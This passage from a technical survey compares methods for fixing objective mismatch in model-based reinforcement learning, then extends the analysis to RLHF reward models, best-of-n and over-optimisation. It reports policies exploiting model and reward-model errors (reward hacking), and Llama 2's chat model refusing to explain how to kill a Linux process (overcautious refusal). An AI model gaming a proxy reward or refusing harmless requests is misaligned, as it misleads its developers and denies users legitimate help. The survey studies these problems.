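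An earlier version used a fixed schedule. In Ma and colleagues' implementation, the weight of old data shrinks by 0.4% per update, halving after about 173 updates. This version learned faster than TOM at first on the simpler Hopper and Walker robots but ended with lower returns, and it did much worse on Ant and Humanoid. Ma and colleagues suggest that a recent policy may have been a bad one, in which case its data should get little weight.

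Yang and colleagues' method, AMPL, is for offline learning, where the program can't add to a fixed dataset. They prove a version of the simulation lemma that weights the model's error by the density ratio, so the bound depends on the model's accuracy in the situations the new policy reaches. The bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon and with the difference between the new policy's choice of actions and the old one's.

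AMPL estimates the ratio without a discriminator. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the time it starts there plus the time it arrives from elsewhere, which implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w(s,a)\,Q(s,a)\big] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w(s,a)\,Q(s',a')\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $a'$ is the new policy's action in $s'$. A network learns $w$ by reducing the difference between the two sides, with the current value function as $Q$.

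On 16 standard datasets, AMPL had an average normalised score of 83.8, against 61.7 for the next best method. The gains came mainly from the maze and simulated-hand tasks. On half-cheetah data from a mediocre policy, AMPL scored 51.7, while COMBO, which uses a fixed likelihood-trained model, scored 73.0. WMOPO, which also weights likelihood by a density ratio, averaged 44.2. It estimates the ratio from full-length simulated trajectories, which may be unreliable if the model is inaccurate.

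When Yang and colleagues replaced the weighted, regularly updated model with one trained once on plain likelihood, average performance fell in all three groups of tasks. It fell most in the mazes, where a good policy has to combine pieces of different recorded routes and so behaves unlike the data. This comparison removes both the weights and the retraining, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights. Three other ways of estimating the ratio generally gave worse results, in some cases because the weights collapsed towards extreme values.

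### Matching the policy gradient

A method can also weight data by how much they affect the next policy update. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, study an algorithm, GAMPS, that computes the policy gradient from real trajectories and uses the model only to estimate $Q$. They bound the error in the gradient and derive a weight for the transition at time $t$:

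$$\omega_t = \gamma^t \;\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)}\;\sum_{l=0}^{t}\big\|\nabla_\theta \log\pi(a_l\mid s_l)\big\|$$

The first factor discounts later transitions, and the second favours trajectories that the current policy would produce. The last factor measures how much a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change the probabilities of the actions so far. If the policy can't change those actions, there is no point in predicting their consequences accurately.

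They illustrate this with a 5×5 grid in which the movement actions work backwards in the lower part. The model's only input is the action, not the position, so it can't be right in both parts. The starting policy is already deterministic in the lower part, so GAMPS gives those transitions almost no weight and learns the upper part correctly, while a model fitted by plain likelihood mixes the dynamics of the two parts. GAMPS also achieved higher returns than likelihood and two model-free methods in a minigolf game and on a simulated swimmer, using 50 and 100 recorded trajectories.

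But the weights contain a product of ratios, which increases their variance. D'Oro and colleagues note that performance can deteriorate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, and suggest stopping when the effective sample size becomes too small. Yang and colleagues doubt that this approach scales to complex offline tasks.

Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, instead define the model's loss as the distance between the policy gradient computed in the model and the true policy gradient. They prove a convergence guarantee for the resulting policy and report promising results on some benchmark problems.

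The Left/Right example shows a limitation of such a loss. Suppose the policy chooses each action half the time and has one parameter, which raises the probability of Right:

| Model | Predicted advantage of Right over Left | Policy gradient | Error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.10 | 0.025 | – |
| A | −0.05 | −0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.0975 | 0.0725 |

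Model B again has no error. A has a smaller error than C, even though A pushes the policy towards the wrong action and C towards the right one. Getting close to the true gradient guarantees improvement only if the remaining error is small enough to preserve the gradient's direction.

### One lower bound for the model and the policy

*Mismatched No More* goes further and derives a single objective that both the model and the policy maximize. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in the real environment, $q(\tau)$ its probability in the model, and $R(\tau)$ its return, again assumed positive. The same step as in TOM's derivation gives

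$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}[R(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log R(\tau) + \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big]$$

The policy and the starting state contribute equally to $p$ and $q$, so they cancel, and only the ratio of the dynamics remains. A second application of the inequality splits the bound into a reward for each step:

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{M(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat M(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

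The policy collects less of this reward when it relies on simulated transitions that rarely happen in reality. Because the objective is a lower bound on performance in the real environment, a policy that scores well on it must also do well there.

In a random environment, the model that maximizes the bound is optimistic. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 or 1 with equal probability, so its true expected reward is 1.5. With an accurate model, the bound is $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$. With a model that assigns probability 2/3 to the larger reward, the bound is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, exactly the log of the true expected reward. This model predicts an expected reward of 1.67, which is too high, but the ratio term cancels the excess.

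$M$ is unknown, so the algorithm (MnM) again trains a classifier, this time to distinguish real next states from simulated ones. If $C$ is the classifier's probability that a next state is real, then $\log \frac{C}{1-C}$ estimates the log ratio. The model learns to produce next states that have high value and that the classifier classifies as real. If the classifier is imperfect, the objective may no longer be a lower bound.

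The researchers tested the full method on small grids. In one, half of the agent's moves were random, and MnM reached the goal sooner than Q-learning, a standard model-free method, trained on the true dynamics. MnM's model had shifted the random moves towards the goal. The result shows that this optimism can speed up learning. But the researchers computed MnM's model from the true dynamics, so the experiment didn't test whether MnM can learn a model from data.

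In a second grid, the model had to make the same predictions throughout each 3×3 block, which blurred the obstacles. The classifier term made the policy avoid the blurred areas and reach the goal. Without it, the agent tried to go through a wall.

On continuous robot tasks, however, the classifier term hurt performance because it discouraged the policy from exploring where the model was poor. A version called MnM-approx therefore drops the term from the policy's reward and uses the ordinary reward $r$. It still trains the model on the new loss, but the model and the policy no longer share an objective, and the guarantee against overestimating the return no longer applies.

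MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on all four tasks with a robot hand, where contact makes the dynamics hard to model. It beat model-free learning on two of those four. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, which suggests that its policy was exploiting the model. MnM-approx's estimates were more accurate and stable. These results support the new model loss but provide little evidence about the value of a shared objective.

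ALM, a later extension, offers some evidence that the shared objective can work. It predicts latent representations instead of states and keeps a ratio term in the policy's reward. Wei and colleagues report that after 200,000 steps, ALM clearly outperformed a model-free method and a likelihood-based latent method on five MuJoCo tasks, and that the ratio term was crucial.

### Training the model through the planner

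The most direct way to remove the mismatch is to adjust the model's parameters so that planning with it gives a higher return. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, set this up as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization inside another:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J\big(\pi_{Q}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q = B^{\theta}Q$$

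Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $B^\theta$ the Bellman update inside the model. The inner problem is planning, which means finding the value function $Q$ that satisfies the model's Bellman equation. The outer problem is to choose the model whose $Q$ leads to the highest return $J$ in the real environment. The method, Optimal Model Design (OMD), smooths the maximum in the Bellman equation so that every step is differentiable.

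The difficulty is to find how $Q$ changes with $\theta$, since planning may take thousands of iterations. The implicit function theorem gives the answer from the final solution alone. If $f(\theta,Q)=0$ defines the solution, then

$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

Suppose the model predicts that a machine gives a reward of $\theta$ at every step. Its value satisfies $Q = \theta + \gamma Q$, so $f = (1-\gamma)Q - \theta$ and the theorem gives $dQ/d\theta = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The computation doesn't depend on how the planner found $Q$.

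With neural networks, Nikishin and colleagues had to make several approximations. They replaced the return with the Bellman error on real transitions, which needed fewer samples. They took one planning step per model update. They replaced the inverse matrix in the theorem with the identity matrix, which in the machine example would give a slope of 1 instead of 100, with the right sign but the wrong size. The full inverse brought no clear benefit in their experiments, perhaps because it helps only near an exact solution that the planner never reaches.

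In tests of OMD on the cart and pole with very small models, a model with a single unit in each hidden layer led to the maximum return of 500, although it predicted a nearly constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. A likelihood-trained model of the same size used its capacity to follow changes in velocity, and its controller did much worse. OMD's state predictions had a larger squared error than those of an untrained network.

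OMD also held up better than likelihood training when the researchers added 16 to 512 dimensions of random noise to the state. They found similar advantages on the half-cheetah. The likelihood-trained baseline there was a simplified MBPO with one deterministic network, so it lacked the ensemble that helps MBPO avoid exploiting model errors.

Like the gains from value-gradient weighting, these gains appear where a likelihood-trained model lacks capacity. The experiments don't show that bilevel training would help a large model that already fits its environment well.

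### Comparisons and costs

Only a few experiments compare these remedies with one another or with value-aware losses:

| Methods compared | Tasks | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| TOM and value-gradient weighting | Five MuJoCo robots | TOM on all but one |
| MnM-approx, value-aware loss (VAML) and value-weighted likelihood | One robot-hand task | MnM-approx |
| OMD and a value-equivalence loss | Cart and pole | OMD |

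The first comparison is the broadest, but its result partly conflicts with earlier work. Voelcker and colleagues found that value-gradient weighting matched MBPO on Hopper with standard networks. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, value-gradient weighting performed poorly on every robot except Ant when used with the original type of model, and it failed on Hopper when used with TOM's type of model. They suspect that value gradients are sensitive to the choice of dynamics model. All the methods also used MBPO's standard settings, which may have suited some better than others.

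The other two comparisons don't test value-aware training at its best. *Mismatched No More* used its own version of VAML, which adds a value-based term to the likelihood loss. Nikishin and colleagues used five random value functions, as in the original value-equivalence experiments. This baseline failed once they added any noise dimensions, but a loss based on the agent's current value estimate might have ignored the noise. None of these papers compares TOM, MnM and OMD with each other.

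All of these methods are also more complicated than maximum-likelihood training. For every 30 updates to its dynamics model, TOM makes 100 to its discriminator and 1,000 to its relevance network. AMPL trains two additional networks and periodically refits the model. MnM's classifier needed wide layers to learn stably, and on the drawer task the model failed to converge in two of five runs. OMD needs second derivatives, and it tended to overestimate values without a standard correction that uses two value networks.

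The resulting models may also be harder to reuse. TOM's model has to change whenever the policy does. OMD's cart-pole model would be little use for moving the cart to a chosen position, since its position predictions are wrong. MnM's optimism is specific to a reward too, but it did no harm in a small transfer test that reused the old model after moving the goal in the random grid to three new places. In two cases, learning was about as fast as with the true dynamics, and in the third, only the optimistic model led to a solution.

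## Does it help to limit how far the policy relies on the model?

Value-aware losses and density ratios are meant to move the model's errors to where they do less harm. Another approach leaves the errors in place and restricts how the policy uses the model, for example by keeping simulated runs short or penalising uncertain predictions. These restrictions have clearly improved control in simulated tasks, especially where the program can't collect new data. But restricting the policy too much lowers the return, and the right amount depends on the dataset.

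### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO's simulated runs (rollouts) last only $k$ steps, but they start from stored real states, so they still cover the later parts of an episode. A rollout from the start of the episode would have to simulate every earlier step first, and errors would compound along the way.

A longer rollout shows more of what the current policy would do, but adds more model error. Janner and colleagues prove that the policy's real return is at least its return under this branching scheme minus a penalty, which simplifies to

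$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far the new policy's action probabilities can be from the old policy's, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on states the new policy visits. One more step lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_m/(1-\gamma)$, so it helps only while $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.05$, the best length is 69 steps, and it falls to zero if $\epsilon_m$ is 0.1 or more.

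An earlier version of the bound used the model's error on the old policy's data and added $2\epsilon_\pi$ to allow for the change of policy. An extra model step then improves the bound only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, which is never true, so by this bound it was never worth using the model. To justify using the model, the researchers measured how its error grows in practice as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data. Even the better bound is only a rough guide, because in the example, with rewards of at most 1, it subtracts about 1,690 from a return that can't exceed 100.

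The experiments give stronger evidence for keeping model rollouts short. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic, the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million. MBPO also updates its policy far more often per real step, but Soft Actor-Critic learned only slightly faster when given as many updates on real data alone.

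Short rollouts also seem to prevent most model exploitation. The Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return.

A fixed rollout length is the same in every state, but a model is usually more accurate in some states than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts accordingly.

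### Penalties for uncertainty

When MBPO's policy exploits an error, the next batch of real data can expose it. Offline learning has no next batch, so most offline methods add some form of pessimism. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, reduce the reward wherever the model is uncertain. A simple penalty of this kind is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,U(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $U$ measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use the standard deviation of the members' average predictions.

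Suppose five models all predict a reward of 0.6 for Left, but predict 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for Right. The average for Right is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised reward for Right is 0.56, so the program chooses Left. This is the better choice if Right is really worth 0.5, but if the average is correct, the program gets 0.1 less reward than it would have from Right.

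The penalty does nothing when the members share an error. If all five predict 0.9 for an action worth 0.3, their disagreement is zero. This can easily happen because the members usually have the same design and learn from the same data. In Aguilar Martín's chess-like game, if the sample games never trigger the rule about counting pieces, no member can learn the rule from resampled versions of those games.

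Some failures occur even with a perfect model. When *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, the penalty-based methods failed completely on most of the environments. A short rollout ends in a state whose value the program has to estimate, and if no data or rollout continues from that state, nothing corrects an overestimate. The methods penalise model error, so they apply no penalty when the dynamics are exact.

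### RAMBO's pessimistic model

Neural networks' uncertainty estimates can be unreliable, so Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, build the pessimism into the model's predictions instead. They set up a game in which the policy tries to raise its expected return and the model tries to lower it, while still fitting the data:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat M\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}} J_{\hat M}(\pi)$$

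The set $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$ contains the models that stay close to the maximum-likelihood model on the recorded states and actions. Finding the worst model in this set is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between improving the policy and training the model to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\hat M) = \lambda\,V^\pi_{\hat M} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \hat M(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

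The first term is the policy's expected return inside the model, and the second is the ordinary likelihood loss. To reduce the first term, the algorithm simulates the current policy and makes better-than-expected outcomes less likely.

With $\lambda = 0$, this is plain maximum likelihood. With a small positive $\lambda$, the likelihood term still dominates on the data, but nothing opposes the first term elsewhere, so the model learns to predict bad outcomes there. If $\lambda$ is too large, training can become unstable and the value estimates extremely negative. Rigter and colleagues used either 0.0003 or 0. (Wei and colleagues put $\lambda$ on the likelihood term, so in their version a larger $\lambda$ means less pessimism.)

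In a small demonstration, actions could range from −1 to 1, but the data covered only −0.3 to 0.3, and larger actions within that range gave better results. A maximum-likelihood model extrapolated this trend, and the policy trained on it chose an action near 1. RAMBO's model predicted poor results outside the range of the data, and its policy chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

The main test used 12 datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

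| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RAMBO, settings chosen by testing in the real environment | 68.9 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen from offline value estimates | 65.5 |
| MOReL | 64.4 |
| RAMBO without the pessimistic term | 57.9 |
| MOPO | 34.5 |

The pessimistic term helped on average, but turning it off ($\lambda = 0$) gave the best result on 4 of the 12 datasets. The large lead over MOPO is also doubtful, since Ni and colleagues later reported an average of 70.3 for MOPO on the same benchmark. On six maze datasets, RAMBO averaged only 11, against 63 for the model-free method IQL.

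### LAMPS

Wei and colleagues contrast RAMBO with LAMPS, an algorithm from Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*. The survey gives the objective of LAMPS's model as

$$\max_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D,\;s'\sim\hat M}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_{\hat M},\;s'\sim\hat M}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $d^\pi_{\hat M}$ describes the states and actions that the policy meets inside the model. Such a model would be optimistic on the data and pessimistic off it, whereas RAMBO's tries to be accurate on the data.

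However, Vemula and colleagues did not train a model this way. They derived a formula that writes the difference between two policies' real returns as the sum of three parts. One part compares the policies' actions inside the model, and the other two are the model's value errors on the states that each policy visits. The survey's objective pushes the two errors in the directions that seem to favour the new policy. Real returns don't depend on the model, so if the policies stay fixed, any gain from changing the errors must reduce the first part by the same amount. Vemula and colleagues instead tried to make these errors small.

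The version of LAMPS tested on MuJoCo robots fits its model by ordinary likelihood. It updates the policy at states from an exploration dataset instead of the states that the current policy visits, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the model's errors elsewhere. LAMPS found better policies with less real experience than a version of MBPO whose model trained on the same exploration data. When that version of MBPO made twice as many policy updates, LAMPS still matched or beat it.

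A second version, LAMPS-MM, trains the model to match values. It needs accurate values for the policy inside the model, which are hard to compute in large problems, so the researchers tried it only on small ones. One offered a choice between a model that was right only about the decisive first move and a model that was right about everything else. Selecting by likelihood always gave the second, while LAMPS-MM usually selected the first.

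### When pessimism guarantees a good policy

Pessimism can guarantee a policy about as good as any that the data cover. Let $J_{\min}(\pi)$ be a policy's lowest return under any model in $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $J_{\min}$, and let $\pi^*$ be any other policy. If the true dynamics are in $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\min}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\min}(\pi^*)$$

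The first step holds because the worst-case return can't exceed the true return, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises $J_{\min}$. So $\hat\pi$ is worse than $\pi^*$ by at most $J(\pi^*) - J_{\min}(\pi^*)$. If the data cover what $\pi^*$ does, every model in the set must predict roughly the same return for it, and this gap is small even if the models are badly wrong about everything else. Ordinary planning lacks this protection, because overestimating the return of a single bad policy can lead it to choose that policy.

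Rigter and colleagues cite a theorem by Uehara and Sun that makes this precise. With high probability, the loss is within a bound that shrinks as the dataset grows and is proportional to $\sqrt{C}$. Here $C$ is no larger than the greatest density ratio between $\pi^*$ and the data. In a one-step choice where 1% of the data are Right, a policy that always chooses Right has a ratio of 100. The bound is then up to 10 times looser than with full coverage, and offsetting this would take roughly 100 times as much data. If Right never appears in the data, the theorem guarantees only a policy about as good as Left.

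The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the true dynamics, an assumption that often fails in large problems. It also assumes an exact solution to the game, while RAMBO uses a fixed $\lambda$ and alternating updates. The guarantee therefore supports the idea behind RAMBO more than the algorithm.

### What pessimism costs in exploration

Ni and colleagues use two slot machines to show a drawback of penalizing uncertainty. The first machine pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays of that machine. The ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first, so with a large enough penalty the program always plays the first. Without a penalty, it learns to try the second machine briefly and then stay with the better one.

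If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the pessimistic program loses 40 payouts on average over 100 plays. If the second machine pays out only 10% of the time and the other program needs five plays to find out, that program loses two payouts on average. But where a single bad trial is dangerous, even five plays could be unacceptable, and Ni and colleagues suggest adding penalties in such settings.

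Pessimism has a further drawback for a program that keeps collecting data, because the program can't learn about uncertain actions if it avoids them. Luo and colleagues describe an older algorithm, R-MAX, that instead assumes the maximum possible reward for any action it hasn't tried often enough in a given state. This leads the program to try the action and correct its model if the assumption was too optimistic.

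### Long rollouts without a penalty

Rawat still presents short rollouts as the right way to use a model with limited accuracy. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, is evidence against this as a general rule. It has no uncertainty penalty and no fixed limit on rollout length. Each rollout uses one of 100 learned models and continues until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. Rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps.

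Long rollouts help because, as in value expansion, they depend less on the estimated value of their final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the rollouts became shorter and the average score on the 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The value estimates in the failed runs were far above the real returns.

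This doesn't contradict MBPO's results, since MBPO used fixed rollout lengths and kept collecting real data that could correct its value estimates. NEUBAY also needed a more stable model. When the network's internal features weren't normalised, the model's predictions diverged after about ten steps. Reducing the ensemble from 100 members to 5 lowered the average score to 65.9. NEUBAY still limits how far the policy relies on the model, because it stops rollouts where the ensemble members disagree too much.

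Its 80.1 compares with 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method on those datasets. On three other groups of tasks it trailed the best pessimistic model-based methods by more, with 28.8 against 64.9 in the mazes. Ni and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to NEUBAY:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 12 robot datasets | 9 robot datasets with narrower data | 3 robot-hand datasets | 4 maze datasets |
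|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The comparison somewhat favours $\lambda = 0$, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for that case. The averages also hide large differences, such as on Hopper data from a mediocre policy, where the best penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

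NEUBAY was among the top methods on 10 of the 18 datasets where the data were poor or moderately varied, but on only 3 of the 15 that came from better policies and covered a narrow range of behaviour.

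## Is a learned reward model in the same position as a learned dynamics model?

Developers train and use a reward model in much the same way as a dynamics model. They fit both by maximum likelihood to a fixed dataset, usually produced by an earlier policy, and then train a new policy to score as well as possible under the fitted model. As the new policy moves away from the data, it can exploit a reward model's errors just as a planner can exploit a dynamics model's. But language model training lacks some features of control problems that the remedies for objective mismatch rely on, and it makes a few other things easier.

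### Objective mismatch in RLHF

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, carried the term "objective mismatch" over to language models. In control, the mismatch is between the dynamics model and the policy. In RLHF, they describe three links that can each fail:

- **Reward model and policy.** Developers tend to assume that the policy is improving as long as its reward is rising, and they spend computing power on finding stable runs in which it keeps rising.
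- **Reward model and evaluation.** Developers train reward models to agree with held-out human preferences, which they typically do 60% to 75% of the time. Nothing guarantees that this agreement matches what users want from the final model.
- **Policy and evaluation.** Training can raise the reward while performance on other tests falls. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch, but it is the easiest place to see it, by plotting test results against reward during training.

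One of their examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", apparently confusing a computer process with a living thing. They suggest that reward models score phrases such as safety warnings too highly, and that training then exploits this. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't establish that this caused the refusals. They could also come from preference data in which people really did favour caution.

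### What differs, and what follows for the remedies

A dynamics model predicts a whole state, and a value-aware loss helps by ignoring the parts of the state that don't affect the value. A reward model has no irrelevant outputs to ignore, because it outputs a single number, which is the quantity the policy maximises. Only a narrower idea carries over to reward models, which is to give more weight to responses where an error would change the policy.

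Scoring a response also takes only one step. The reward model scores text that the policy wrote, not a predicted state, so errors don't compound over simulated transitions. MBPO's short rollouts therefore have no direct counterpart for reward models.

Density ratios are much easier to compute. Methods such as TOM need a discriminator to estimate how often the current policy meets a given transition. A language model assigns a known probability to every response, so its developers can calculate the ratio directly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the weight for a preference pair:

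$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

The probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ doesn't depend on the policy, so it cancels out of the weights. Ackermann and colleagues also explain why the weights can matter even with unlimited data. If no reward model in the class matches human preferences exactly, the best fit to the old policy's responses will usually differ from the best fit to the new policy's. The same problem arises in Ross and Bagnell's agnostic case.

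A ratio can be easy to calculate and still vary widely. If the new policy makes each token of a 300-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 390.

The last difference makes things harder, because no environment returns the true reward. A robot that plans with a bad dynamics model still collects real rewards, which show that something is wrong. A language model trained against a bad reward model sees only the bad model's scores. Lambert and Calandra give this as the reason why many remedies from control won't apply directly. Bilevel methods such as OMD are the clearest case, since they adjust the model to improve an outer loss measured on real experience. In RLHF, measuring that loss would mean collecting new human judgements each time the policy changed. (Where a program can check the answer, as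 in much of mathematics, the true reward is cheap, but then there is less need for a learned one.)

### A bound on the reward error

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a dynamics model's forecast of a policy's return can be. The counterpart for a reward model is simpler. For a given prompt, let $r$ be the reward model's score, $r_G$ the ground-truth reward, and $\rho(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the density ratio between the new policy and the one that produced the data. Re-weighting the old policy's responses gives

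$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r_G] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho\,(r-r_G)\big]$$

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r_G]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r-r_G)^2\big]}$$

The error in the new policy's average score is at most the root mean square density ratio times the reward model's root mean square error on the old policy's responses. This bound has no horizon factor, which was 10,000 in the simulation lemma at a discount of 0.99. The density ratio and the reward model's error are also multiplied rather than added, so a reward model with no error on the old policy's responses would stay accurate for any policy that the old one covers.

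Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this dependence is unavoidable. Take any method that works by sampling responses from the old policy and scoring them with the reward model. They prove that there are cases where it falls short of some better policy by at least a quarter of the bound for that policy. (The result applies once the mean squared ratio can be 16 or more.)

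For best-of-$n$, the density ratio is at most $n$, and if no two responses tie, its mean square is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. The possible error therefore grows with the square root of $n$.

The bound also shows a weakness of the usual KL penalty, which limits the average log of the ratio, not the average of its square. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its probability on responses that the old policy produced one time in a million, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, roughly the same as for best-of-7, but the root mean square ratio is 100, compared with about 1.9 for best-of-7. A policy can therefore have a modest KL divergence and still give substantial probability to responses for which the reward model had almost no data.

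### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless, and a reward model gives these responses its highest score but ranks all the others correctly. The model misranks a random pair only if exactly one of the two responses is worthless, which happens with probability $2\times0.001\times0.999 \approx 0.002$, so its ranking accuracy is about 99.8%.

But best-of-$n$ returns a worthless response whenever the sample contains one, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$. To see the effect on quality, let the true rewards of the good responses be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with exact scores, and give the worthless responses a true reward of 0 and a score of 1:

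| $n$ | Chance of returning a worthless response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The score always rises with $n$, while the true reward peaks at 31 samples and eventually falls below that of a single random response. The root mean square error is 0.032, so the bound limits the error in the average score to 0.22 at $n=100$ and 0.71 at $n=1,000$. The actual errors are 0.095 and 0.63, so the bound is fairly tight here.

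Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a similar limit from ranking errors alone. They measure a policy by its win rate, how often its response beats one from the old policy. The error in best-of-$n$'s win rate is at most $n$ times the share of pairs ranked wrongly. In the example, this bound is 0.2 for $n=100$ but more than 1 for $n=1,000$, where it guarantees nothing because a win rate can't exceed 1.

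They also prove that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ achieves nearly the best possible win rate. Huang and colleagues had found that best-of-$n$ can fall short even with the best $n$, but they measured average reward, which a few very bad responses can lower a lot. In both analyses, performance gets worse when $n$ is too large.

### How over-optimisation grows

The rise and fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 follows a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold score is approximately

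$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ has lost its whole gain by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1,000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60,000$. (The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.)

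Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy scores can't explain the fall in true reward. If the true reward is also Gaussian and has the same variance as the noise, it still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Noise with more extreme values might produce a fall, but Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

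Policies over-optimised less against proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies had less to gain from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

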